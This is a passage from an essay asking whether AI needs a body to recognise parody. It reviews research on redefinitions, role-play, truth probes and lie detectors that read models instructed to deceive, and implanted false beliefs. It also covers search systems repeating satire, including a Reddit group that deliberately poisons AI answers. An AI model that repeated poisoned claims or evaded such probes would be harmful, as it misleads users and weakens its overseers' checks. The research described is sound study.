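A defender of the bodily argument can accept all these results. The models received recordings, as a television viewer does, but they did not move around, push things to see what happened, or need anything. A robot vacuum cleaner is more embodied than Gemini in this respect, because it bumps into furniture and has to return to its charger before the battery runs out. So the failure of sound and pictures to help is not evidence against the claim that a body is necessary. Success would not prove the claim either, because the recordings might help only by supplying information.

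The results count against the simpler idea that models misread parody only because they can't see or hear. Some of these models could do both, but they still mistook liveliness for sarcasm and missed the turn of the paper.

Testing the bodily claim itself would take systems that differ only in their experience. Researchers could train three copies of the same network on the same text, with the same amount of computation:

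| System | Additional experience |
|---|---|
| Reader | None |
| Watcher | Recordings of everything the actor senses and does |
| Actor | Control of a robot that must avoid damage and keep its battery charged |

The important control is the watcher, which gets the same information as the actor but never chooses an action or faces the consequences. Without it, nobody could tell whether an actor that did well had benefited from acting or just from seeing more of the world.

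All three systems would then judge the same new pieces of writing, without sound or pictures. Half the pieces would be about bodily matters such as exercise classes and long-haul flights, and half about paperwork such as award citations. Each half would mix parodies with sincere pieces that were just as extravagant, and people would have to find the two halves equally hard. Researchers would compare the systems' sensitivity (d′).

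If the watcher and actor did equally well and both beat the reader, the benefit would come from information about the world. If the actor beat the watcher, acting or having needs would matter, and a fourth system that acted but whose battery never ran down could help separate the two. If the advantage appeared only on the bodily pieces, it would fit the modest claim that experience helps with things people feel but seldom write down. A software agent with digital tasks could replace the robot to test the view that intelligence needs grounding but not embodiment.

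The same design would work for the social argument. One system would talk with people who challenged its mistakes and answered its questions, while a control system read the transcripts of those conversations.

If the actor won, it would show that interactive experience helps, but not that it is the only way to learn. To support the word "only" in step 2, researchers would also have to train larger readers on more text and find that they never caught up. A tie would also be inconclusive, because looking after a battery for a few months may be too unlike a childhood to make a difference.

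## How models handle context that overrides ordinary meaning

The staff newsletter that printed the spoof award citation might also carry, just below it, a notice that the car park closes on Friday. A reader has to recognise the citation as a joke but still take the notice literally, or they won't know to park elsewhere that day.

In a context override, the surrounding situation or text cancels or replaces a word's ordinary meaning or force. Researchers have studied overrides that are simpler than parody, such as invented definitions, games that call for false answers, and role-play. Some have also examined what happens inside the model.

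### When "doctor" means "forest"

Contracts and technical manuals often give a familiar word a special meaning. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured how much the familiar meaning still interferes by borrowing the logic of the Stroop test. In that test, people are slower to name the ink colour when the word "red" appears in blue. In one of Wang's prompts, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to give a word related to "doctor" using only the glossary. "Forest" fits the glossary, while "hospital" fits the ordinary meaning. The control version replaces "doctor" with a word that has no strong link to either answer, such as "class".

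Wang calculated how strongly a model preferred the glossary's answer in each version:

S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

Interference is the amount of this preference that the model loses when the defined word is a familiar one:

interference = average S with neutral words − S with "doctor"

For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, S averaged 16.64 with six neutral words and was 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.61. These are natural logarithms, so the model assigned "forest" about 17 million times the probability of "hospital" with a neutral word, but only about 3,000 times with "doctor". "Forest" was still the more likely word with "doctor", so a test that only counted right answers would not have detected the interference.

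All 11 models in the study showed interference on average, with means from 1.31 to 2.71, so "doctor" is an unusually strong case. About a fifth of the individual comparisons showed no interference. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions showed less, other things being equal. The much larger models of late 2026 may show even less, but none of the 11 had more than about nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

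A word's familiar meaning interferes more with a new definition when its ordinary association is stronger. To measure the association for "doctor", Wang asked for a related word without providing a glossary, and compared the probabilities of "hospital" and "forest". Interference grew by about 0.11 units for each extra unit of preference for the ordinary answer, both on the same logarithmic scale, after adjustment for word frequency, model size and other differences. The link held for arbitrary definitions, words with several meanings and technical terms, but not for definitions that swap opposites, such as "small" meaning "big".

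People show interference in the original Stroop test, so interference isn't a sign of a missing body. Success on this task is also weak evidence against the argument that AI needs a body, because defenders of that argument can say that following a glossary is the kind of symbol manipulation a text-trained system should be good at.

Parody also differs from redefinition in that it keeps a word's ordinary meaning. The glossary replaces the meaning of "doctor", so any influence from the old meaning is a mistake. In the spoof citation, "valour" still means courage, but the writer doesn't seriously claim that the word fits the manager. Readers have to keep the ordinary meaning in mind to get the joke, so a model that could switch it off completely would do well on Wang's test but might miss the parody.

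To test what restores the lost preference, Wang also copied internal activity from the control version into the version with the familiar word, in five models with one to two billion parameters. Copying it at three places (the word being defined, its new meaning, and the later question) restored 92 to 106 per cent of the loss. When the activity for the new meaning came from a different test item, recovery fell in all 142 cases. The familiar answer also became less likely in those cases, but the likelihood of the glossary's answer fell even more. Suppressing the old meaning is therefore not enough if the model does not retain the new one. This experiment used only definitions that swap opposites, and the substituted activity usually belonged to a different word, which may explain much of the drop in recovery.

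### How one sentence can undo a definition

Outside a glossary, people rarely announce that they have stopped using a word in a special sense and gone back to its normal one. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, studied how a model responds to such a change. They tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. In their example, the prompt tells the model to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse", and the model then completes a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray.

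Averaged over all the pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the instructed word ("letter" in this example) from 0 to 59 per cent and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18 to 2 per cent. The effect was largely limited to sentences where the new meaning made sense. In a sentence about putting a stamp on an envelope, where the new meaning of "letter" makes no sense, the model did not switch its answer to "mouse".

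Goworek and Dubossarsky then added another sentence between the instruction and the completion, without saying what it was for. The table shows the effect of similar sentences placed after the instruction to read "letter" as "mouse".

| Added sentence | What it suggests | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|
| The letter eats crumbs | "Letter" does mean a mouse | Almost none |
| She posted the letter | "Letter" keeps its ordinary meaning | "Letter" becomes less likely but stays ahead |
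| The mouse eats crumbs | A mouse is still called a mouse | "Mouse" overtakes "letter" |
| She posted the mouse | "Mouse" means a letter | "Mouse" overtakes "letter" |

Without a redefinition, the added sentences hardly changed the completions. After one, a single sentence could reverse it.

This looks like weak rule-following, and a model that abandons a definition so easily would interpret contracts poorly. If a contract defines "the premises" as the ground floor, that definition still applies when a later clause uses the phrase loosely.

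But people also revise instructions in light of what comes next. Goworek and Dubossarsky imagine someone who says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left. The listener may well conclude that the speaker no longer wants tea. Similarly, "The mouse eats crumbs" is evidence that the writer has not adopted the new usage. Readers of parody need this flexibility because often the only sign that a spoof has ended is that the next item is ordinary. A reader who expected an announcement would take the car park notice as part of the joke.

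The main instruction makes it hard to choose between these readings, because it concerns how to interpret "letter", not which word to write. A person could follow it perfectly and still call a mouse a mouse. Goworek and Dubossarsky also tried a wording that told the model to change only its interpretation and not the words it produced. A model that obeyed this wording exactly would have written "mouse" throughout, but they found a similar pattern on a subset of 56 pairs. That result favours weak rule-following, at least in this model.

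Repetition may explain part of the pattern more simply. Language models tend to reuse words that have just appeared, and both of the sentences that brought back "mouse" contain it. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because "She posted the letter" repeats "letter" yet makes that word less likely. A clearer test would tell the model either that later ordinary uses cancel the definition or that they don't, and compare its behavior in the two cases. It would also need human participants, whom neither of these studies had, and more than one model.

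### What a truth probe detects on opposite day

The children's game opposite day, in which players give the opposite of the true answer, is closer to parody than a glossary is. A player who says that the Earth is larger than the Sun uses every word in its ordinary sense but isn't committed to the claim.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used this game to study Gemma 3 27B from the inside. They gave it yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with an answer already filled in. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the answer, and trained a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. For a set of new questions, they then calculated a margin:

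margin = Σ [score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer]

A positive margin means the probe scores right answers higher than wrong ones overall, and a negative margin means the reverse.

With no earlier conversation, the margin was clearly positive. It turned negative when the researchers inserted a short script in which a user declares opposite day and the model gives two absurd answers, including that America's largest companies are in Antarctica. A probe for ethical answers also reversed.

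One explanation is that the probe detected whether an answer was appropriate rather than whether it was true. In ordinary conversation the true answer is also the appropriate one, so a probe trained there may have learned to detect appropriateness. On opposite day the appropriate answer is false, and the probe's output matched the appropriate answer. If so, the researchers were looking for something else but found a sign that the model registers the frame.

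Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a more robust probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, labelling every answer by whether it was factually true. A probe that only detected appropriate answers would fail on the opposite-day half.

### Role-play and openly framed fiction

Even the more robust probe reversed during some conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Other systems or people had written these conversations, and the researchers replayed them as though Gemma had taken part. They got a similar result when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself.

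The probe's readings reversed only for questions related to the conversation and stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Gemma's percentage of correct answers followed a similar pattern.

| Questions about | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
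| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The opposite-day rule covers every question, and Gemma applied it to nearly all the general ones. The chakra role covers much less, and Gemma mostly kept it within those limits. It stayed in role on every question about chakras but answered 95 per cent of the general questions correctly. The role also had some effect on its answers about what kind of system it is, though a model playing a god could hardly answer those correctly while staying in character.

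The consciousness results are harder to interpret, because people disagree about the right answers. Lampinen and colleagues counted the model's denials of conscious experience as factual. The chakra questions are less open to dispute, and the probe reversed on those too.

The internal readings could also change direction quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one maintained that they were conscious and the other denied it. After a few exchanges, the readings swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. They probably reflect who is speaking rather than a lasting change of mind. A reader of parody also has to keep track of who is speaking.

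Openly framed fiction changed the probe's readings much less than the role-play did. The researchers inserted a conversation in which a user asks for a science fiction story and the model supplies one. A story about a civilisation living inside the Sun barely changed the readings. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed them somewhat more.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models adapt more when a conversation casts them in a role than when the pretence is explicit. If the same is true of parody, a clearly labelled spoof should be safer than a deadpan one, which fits the weakest version of Poe's law. But the two conditions differ in more than the label. In the role-play, the model speaks in the first person over several exchanges, and the conversation is still going when the questions arrive. The explicitly fictional story is already complete by then, so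 a question about the Sun is naturally about the real Sun. The small shift after the story may therefore show that the model correctly left the fiction behind. Asking what is true *within the story* would test whether it can also answer according to the fiction.

Leaving a role was harder. The researchers added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the scripted model criticises its earlier answers. The probe's readings for the chakra questions then moved only partway back towards the truth.

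The effects of role-play depended on model size. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, while the 4-billion version hardly changed. Wang found less interference from old meanings in larger models. In both cases, context had more influence on the larger models. That helps when the context is a glossary, but it can also draw a model further into a delusional conversation.

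### Whether the true answer survives the role

Two other studies found that a model playing a role usually retains information about what is true, although the reversals in Gemma might suggest that this information is lost.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They studied claims that people of the time accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that an invisible "aether" carries light waves. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers, a truth probe's reading for such claims rose by only 0.05 on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

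The model's behaviour also suggested that the role was shallow. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a claim into the model's previous answer and then told it that many experts disagreed. The model stood by outdated claims 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for claims that were true both then and now. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. More intensive character training, which included examples of the character reflecting on itself, raised the figure for outdated claims to 62 per cent, so developers can train a model to take on a role more deeply.

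von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, offer a possible reason why probes can seem to lose the truth. They told three models to play characters such as a medieval physician, a conspiracy theorist and a wizard from *Harry Potter*. After the same character prompt, they placed either the true answer or the character's false one, and tested whether eight existing probes could tell them apart. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. For Llama 3.3 70B, two of the probes scored only 0.33 and 0.44, meaning that they tended to rank the character's false answers higher.

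Many of these probes had learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions rather than whether it is correct. In one test, the task is to give the sum of 7 + 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. All but one of the older probes scored below 0.5 on such items. The exception had given reversed readings elsewhere, so its score here is weak evidence that it detects correctness.

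von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the system had orders to answer falsely. It scored 0.976 on the character test with Llama, and at least 0.900 with the other two models. The information about what is true was therefore still present while the models played their parts. Fictional characters were the hardest for the new probe. One of them is a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*, who must say whether British law permits only one political party. The true answer for the real Britain is false in the novel, and a model may register both.

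These findings are hard to reconcile with Lampinen's, since the more robust probe in that study was also trained on examples where the rules called for false answers. The difference may lie in the conversations, because von Klinski and colleagues used one question at a time, whereas Gemma had several exchanges about its own nature. Running the new probe on the consciousness and chakra conversations would help show whether the truth had become unreadable or the older probe had missed it.

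All this concerns roles that the model itself plays. Recognising that someone else is playing a role is a different task, but it requires a similar separation. A reader of the spoof citation has to track what the invented chairman asserts separately from what really happened to the intern.

### Claims that a model accepts for the sake of argument

People can also reason from a claim without accepting it. To enjoy the citation, a reader has to follow the chairman's logic, in which naming an intern within four minutes counts as brave. The reader then has to drop that logic when asked whether the manager deserves a bonus.

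Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models accept false claims given in a prompt. They had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. They also fine-tuned other models on thousands of invented documents written as if the same claims were true. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to the obviously false idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

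Slocum and colleagues gave models false claims through prompting or fine-tuning. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal figure is about 350°F. The researchers tested whether models would apply this claim to indirectly related problems, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, where hotter ovens wear out sooner. Both the prompted and the fine-tuned models did. But the prompted models often abandoned the claims when another model argued against them or when the researchers asked for a critique. The fine-tuned models usually kept all but the most absurd ones.

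The prompted models thus behaved rather like people who accept a premise for the sake of argument. Compliance may explain some of their retreat, since Sturgeon's fine-tuned model also abandoned about a third of the *true* claims on which it was challenged. But compliance can't explain all of it, because the models that had learned the claims from documents mostly maintained them against the same arguments.

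Standard truth probes did not reveal the difference. They usually classified the prompted claims as true and the real facts as false, even though the models would drop the claims under pressure. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes that could distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They caution that a model may still believe a falsehood that a probe can distinguish. For example, the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe might detect that.

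A model can also distance itself from a claim in its prompt by saying where the claim came from. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false statements in a specially marked part of the prompt. In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B went along with the false statement in 30 per cent of its responses, but it did so without naming the prompt as the source in only 8 per cent of its responses. According to the echo theory, recognising irony depends on this kind of attribution.

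Sutradhar and Roger wanted to remove this distance because researchers sometimes need a model to treat an invented situation as real during a safety test. They fine-tuned the model on documents about many false facts, each preceded by the relevant fact in the marked part of the prompt. On simple questions about false facts it had not seen in training, the share of responses in which the model used the false fact as its own knowledge rose from 9 to 86 per cent. Developers can therefore teach a model to ignore the difference between a claim in the prompt and a fact, using only text. The model had distinguished the two before this fine-tuning, and it had no body or social life either before or after.

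Slocum and colleagues also translated the model's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". Before the special training, a false statement in the prompt produced many more of these terms than usual. Afterwards, it produced about as few as a true statement. The result from before the training conflicts with what the standard probes found in prompted models, but this test used a much larger model, more persuasive prompts and a different method of measurement. Challenging the model also dislodged the false facts more easily after the special training than after training on a single fact, so a low count of these terms does not guarantee a firm belief.

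### Signals that a probe can read but a model may not use

Even a good probe may detect a signal that the model doesn't use, so researchers also have to change the signal and see whether the model's answer changes.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied an established truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a tool that breaks the model's activity into thousands of simpler features and ranked them twice, once by how closely they matched the probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only about 12 per cent of the top features appeared on both lists.

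Removing features on both lists changed between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed about 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. Much of the information this probe used therefore had little influence on the model's answers, although some of it clearly mattered.

An earlier study, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), found that such signals play a causal role in reasoning from context. It gave models with 7 to 13 billion parameters pairs of statements about a picture, for example that four children are playing in water and that the children are wet. Changing the internal representation of the first statement, so that it read as more or less true, also affected the reading of the second. A supposition therefore influenced how the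 models represented its consequences. But irrelevant context, including unrelated sentences and even strings of random characters, could also shift the readings.

Changing a signal inside a model can have different effects in different conversations. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's activity that normally made it more likely to answer "yes". When they pushed the activity in that direction after the chakra conversation, Gemma became more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, the same push still worked roughly as expected. If researchers one day use a probe to find a signal for "the writer does not mean this", they will have to check that the signal affects the model's answers, and that it means the same thing in a deadpan parody as in the labelled examples used to train the probe.

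## Parody in search answers, moderation and copyright assessment

In the experiments on context override, models received a pretence along with signs that it was a pretence. Systems in everyday use often process a joke that someone has copied to a page without those signs.

### How a joke about rocks became advice

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These are short answers that a language model writes from search results, and they appear above the ordinary links. A reporter received one with the claim that "eating the right rocks can be good for you", according to Fortune (2024). Another included advice to mix an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to hold the cheese on.

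The rock advice started as an article in *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper. *AI Overviews*, a blog post Google published after the complaints, explains how the advice got into the answer. Hardly anyone had searched for how many rocks to eat, and few serious pages discussed the question. But a geological software company had republished the article on its website. The search found it there, under the name of a normally serious publisher, and the model summarised it and linked to it.

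Google had built the system to show only information that the top search results support. That rule makes the model less likely to invent facts, but it doesn't stop the model from repeating a joke when the joke is the top result. Without the page, the model would probably have advised against eating rocks, but it had to put the page ahead of what it had learned in training, much like a model given a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest".

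The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* blamed the mistake on the lack of an ability that "real human beings" mostly have. Rocks and glue suit the argument that AI needs a body, since anyone who has bitten on grit knows something relevant about eating stones, but people have also written plenty about the dangers of swallowing either. The system needed to check the page against that knowledge or trace the article back to *The Onion*. A body might have helped it check the page, but the original publisher's name would have been enough.

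Google's repairs mostly restricted what the system could use and when it would answer. The company made more than a dozen changes, including detecting nonsensical questions, limiting satire, and relying less on forum posts where they might give misleading advice. It also pointed out that many of the circulating screenshots were fakes, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy, so some of the people who mocked Google's system had believed fake answers themselves.

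The glue advice, which came from a joke on the discussion site Reddit, soon reappeared from a different source. 9to5Google reported that a developer, Colin McMillen, searched for how much glue to add to pizza and got an answer based on news articles about the original mistake. The AI Overview *used* advice that the articles had *mentioned* only to report it. Limiting satire could not have prevented this, because the articles were sincere.

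### Spoofs and fabrications since then

Search answers have also drawn on jokes that were clearly labelled as such. GeekWire reported that in 2024 AI Overviews drew on a story from The Needling, a site that calls itself "Seattle's Only Real Fake News". The joke in the story's headline was that Mount Rainier would not erupt in readers' lifetimes, except possibly at the very end.

On 1 April 2020, the journalist Ben Black wrote on the community news site Cwmbran Life that the Welsh town had set a world record for roundabouts per square kilometre. The next day he added a note saying it was a joke. According to TechSpot, a more prominent publication nevertheless ran the story as news and refused to take it down when Black asked. In 2025, an AI Overview presented the record as fact. The publication's editors had bodies and colleagues, but a person can't know how many roundabouts Cwmbran has just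 from having these. Reading Black's note would have been enough for the editors to recognise the joke, and for the model too, if the system passed it that part of the page.

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Its Search Assist feature scans the web, writes a brief answer and links to one or two sources, according to its help pages. For this answer, it cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). The story had been a running joke in a Reddit group that tries to get AI systems to repeat misinformation. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) reports that the group has 46,000 followers.

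Group members who posted about the president's rabies were joking with one another, but they wanted software to treat their claims as fact. Amy's praise for her awful performance is likewise a joke when she says it to Cathy, who was there, but an attempt to deceive when she says it to the director. DuckDuckGo said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and fixed the answer. Recognising humour better might not have helped Search Assist, since the WKNA49 article presented the story as news. The most useful clue was the lack of other coverage. News organisations everywhere would have reported a president's death, so a search that found only one obscure site and an irrelevant report was strong evidence that he hadn't died.

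The incident is also weak evidence about the most capable models, because DuckDuckGo's AI tools mostly use small, cheap ones such as GPT-5.4 nano and Claude 4.5 Haiku (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*).

Systems make the same kind of mistake when nobody is joking. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes investigating a Texas company that claimed on its website to have more than 850 employees and oil storage at six sites worldwide. One AI Overview repeated the company's claims, and another listed it among the winners of an award. The company legally exists, but almost everything on the website appears to be fiction.

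Elliott, an investigative reporter, was also briefly fooled, but then started checking. The executives had left no trace online. The company's Texas phone numbers also appeared in listings for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctors' office, and nobody answered them. The website's code contained a message from an AI website builder inviting its user to request a missing feature "in your next prompt". Elliott needed suspicion, time and a telephone to do this checking. A software agent could do nearly all of it, but a system that instantly summarizes the top results does not.

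Two tests published in August 2026 found mixed results on how well chatbots resist false stories. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and the company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. They asked popular chatbots and the largest search engines these questions, and NPR concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims, in some cases after it had published corrections.

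Ars Technica's *Testing suggests Google's AI Overviews tells millions of lies per hour* (2026) reports a *New York Times* analysis that found about 90 per cent of AI Overviews' answers correct overall. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) put the audience at over two billion people, so the remaining tenth is a great many wrong answers. These figures don't show how many of the errors begin with satire. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 show that the problem continued after Google's 2024 repairs and isn't confined to Google.

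### The sweating face and the two buttons

Moderators have the opposite problem. A search system that misses a joke repeats it, whereas a moderator who misses one may delete it.

In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating man has to choose between two red buttons. The user had replaced the man's face with a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." A user in Sri Lanka reported the post. Two moderators found that it broke the rules, but they disagreed about which rule. Facebook removed it as cruel and insensitive, then decided on appeal that it was hate speech instead, and did not tell the user that the reason had changed.

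The user appealed to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews moderation decisions by Facebook's owner, now Meta. In its 2021 decision, *“Two buttons” meme*, a majority of the Board ordered Facebook to restore the post. They reasoned that people normally use this cartoon to expose a contradiction, not to recommend either button. Here the contradiction was denying that the killings were genocide while also justifying them. The flag showed whose contradiction it was, and the "thinking face" emoji above the cartoon suggested sarcasm. The majority concluded that the user was attributing both statements to the Turkish government to condemn them, which is almost exactly how the echo theory describes irony.

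Facebook had argued that the sweating man could be condemning or embracing the statements. A minority of the Board agreed that the user's intent was unclear, and added that satire can be ambiguous but must make clear whom it attacks.

Part of this disagreement is about how sure a judge should be before calling something satire. In its rules, Facebook asked people who repeated hateful statements to make their intent clear, and allowed moderators to remove a post if it wasn't. Such a rule catches more hate speech posing as humour but also removes more deadpan satire. The majority objected that satire loses some of its effect if satirists have to announce what they mean.

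The procedure made an already difficult judgement harder. Facebook had dropped its exception for humour because it could not define what is funny in a way that worked at its scale. It kept a narrower exception for satire but left it out of the public rules. The Oversight Board told Facebook to publish the exception, to let users say in an appeal that a post is satirical, and to give moderators enough time and access to colleagues with local knowledge. Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its ‘Satire Exception’ for Moderating Content* reports that Facebook agreed to add the exception to its public rules. But in a later case, *Elon Musk Satire* (2024), the Board still criticised Meta's handling of satire and referred to its earlier advice.

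Everyone who handled the two-buttons post was human, so the lack of a body cannot explain its removal. The moderators needed to know how people use the cartoon and what the Turkish government says about 1915. Both are documented in writing, and the majority cited the Turkish foreign ministry's statement of its position. A written description alone was apparently enough for one member of the public who knew the background and told the Board that "this meme, as described," mocked denial of the genocide and not its victims.

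The social argument is stronger here than the bodily one. Moderators with local knowledge would probably have got much of it by living among people who argue about these events. But a model trained on text containing those arguments has some of the same knowledge. In January 2025, Meta announced that it had begun using language models for a second opinion on some posts before enforcing its rules. The announcement included no figures for satire. A fair test would give a model the whole post, the comment thread and the actual rule, and check whether it refers unclear cases to a person. It should not count every disagreement with the Board as an error, because the Board itself was divided even after commissioning outside research on the politics and language.

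### Scoring parody for copyright

In 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union defined parody for copyright law in a case about a calendar handed out by Johan Deckmyn, a Flemish nationalist politician. Its cover imitated a well-known comic book but showed the mayor of Ghent scattering coins, with people of colour and people in veils picking them up. The heirs of the comic's author sued. The court held that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and express humour or mockery. It also required national courts to strike a fair balance between the parodist's freedom of expression and the rights of the work's owners, who may have a legitimate interest in not having the work associated with a discriminatory message.

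*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) turns the Deckmyn test into questions for a language model, as one part of a larger system for assessing whether AI-generated text copies protected writing. Suppose, for example, that the writer of the spoof award citation had borrowed phrases from the citation for last year's real winner, and that the real citation's author complained.

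| Question | What the model looks for | In the spoof citation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text evoke the source? | References, characters or imitation of style | Phrases from last year's citation |
| Is it noticeably different? | Real changes in content and message | The hero now blames an intern |
| Is it humorous? | Exaggeration, irony, absurdity or wordplay | "Valour under questioning" |
| Does it mock or criticise? | A target, such as the work, its author or society | The manager |
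| Is there a fair balance? | Proportionate copying and no discrimination | A few phrases, and no slurs |

The model places each answer on a five-level scale. It then considers all five, giving most weight to evocation and difference and least to fair balance, and chooses a final score of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Anyone who disagrees with the result can see which answer led to it, which is an advantage over asking only "Is this parody?"

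Weighting creates a problem, though, because strong answers to some questions can make up for a missing requirement. Scharrenberg and Sun do not give exact weights for parody, so take 30 per cent each for evocation and difference, 15 each for humour and mockery, and 10 for fair balance. A solemn, unauthorised sequel to a novel might score 1 for evocation, difference and balance, and 0 for humour and mockery. Its weighted total would be

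0.30 + 0.30 + 0 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.70

That is closest to the second-highest score, yet the sequel isn't a parody at all. A rule closer to the court's definition would use the weakest requirement, and accept either humour or mockery:

parody = min(evocation, difference, max(humour, mockery))

This gives the sequel a score of 0. Fair balance would then be a separate question. The model might still reject the sequel under the existing system, because it sets the final score itself and doesn't have to follow the arithmetic. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge the problem and suggest adding rules of this kind.

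Their validation is encouraging but very limited. For each of the system's ten assessments, including parody, they prepared five pairs of short texts, one for each level of the scale. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored every pair five times. On each assessment, at least 92 per cent of its scores were at or near the intended level. For parody, there were 25 scores of only five pairs, all made to fit the definitions the model was applying. The main experiments added little, because they used passages from old Dutch literature and included no requests for parody. Scharrenberg and Sun say the results show that the scoring is stable, but do not show that a lawyer or a court would agree with it.

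The model was less consistent on pastiche, which is imitation without mockery, and sometimes gave both strong and weak scores to the same sort of homage. A judge can find that a work expresses humour or mockery, as the Deckmyn test requires, without laughing. This counts against the bodily argument if its defenders say that a judge has to feel amusement or affection to tell mockery from tribute. The questions also leave out facts that a court would want, such as whether the new work takes sales from the original, which sales records would help to establish but having a body would not.

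The social argument is stronger on the question of fair balance. When a court decides it, the judges must give reasons and have the authority to bind both sides, and the parties can appeal. A model's score has no such authority, just as the passer-by in Austin's example had no authority to name the ship. A model therefore may not decide a case, but it may still be able to recognise a parody. To test whether it can, Scharrenberg and Sun propose comparing its scores with the judgements of copyright lawyers, literary scholars and judges.
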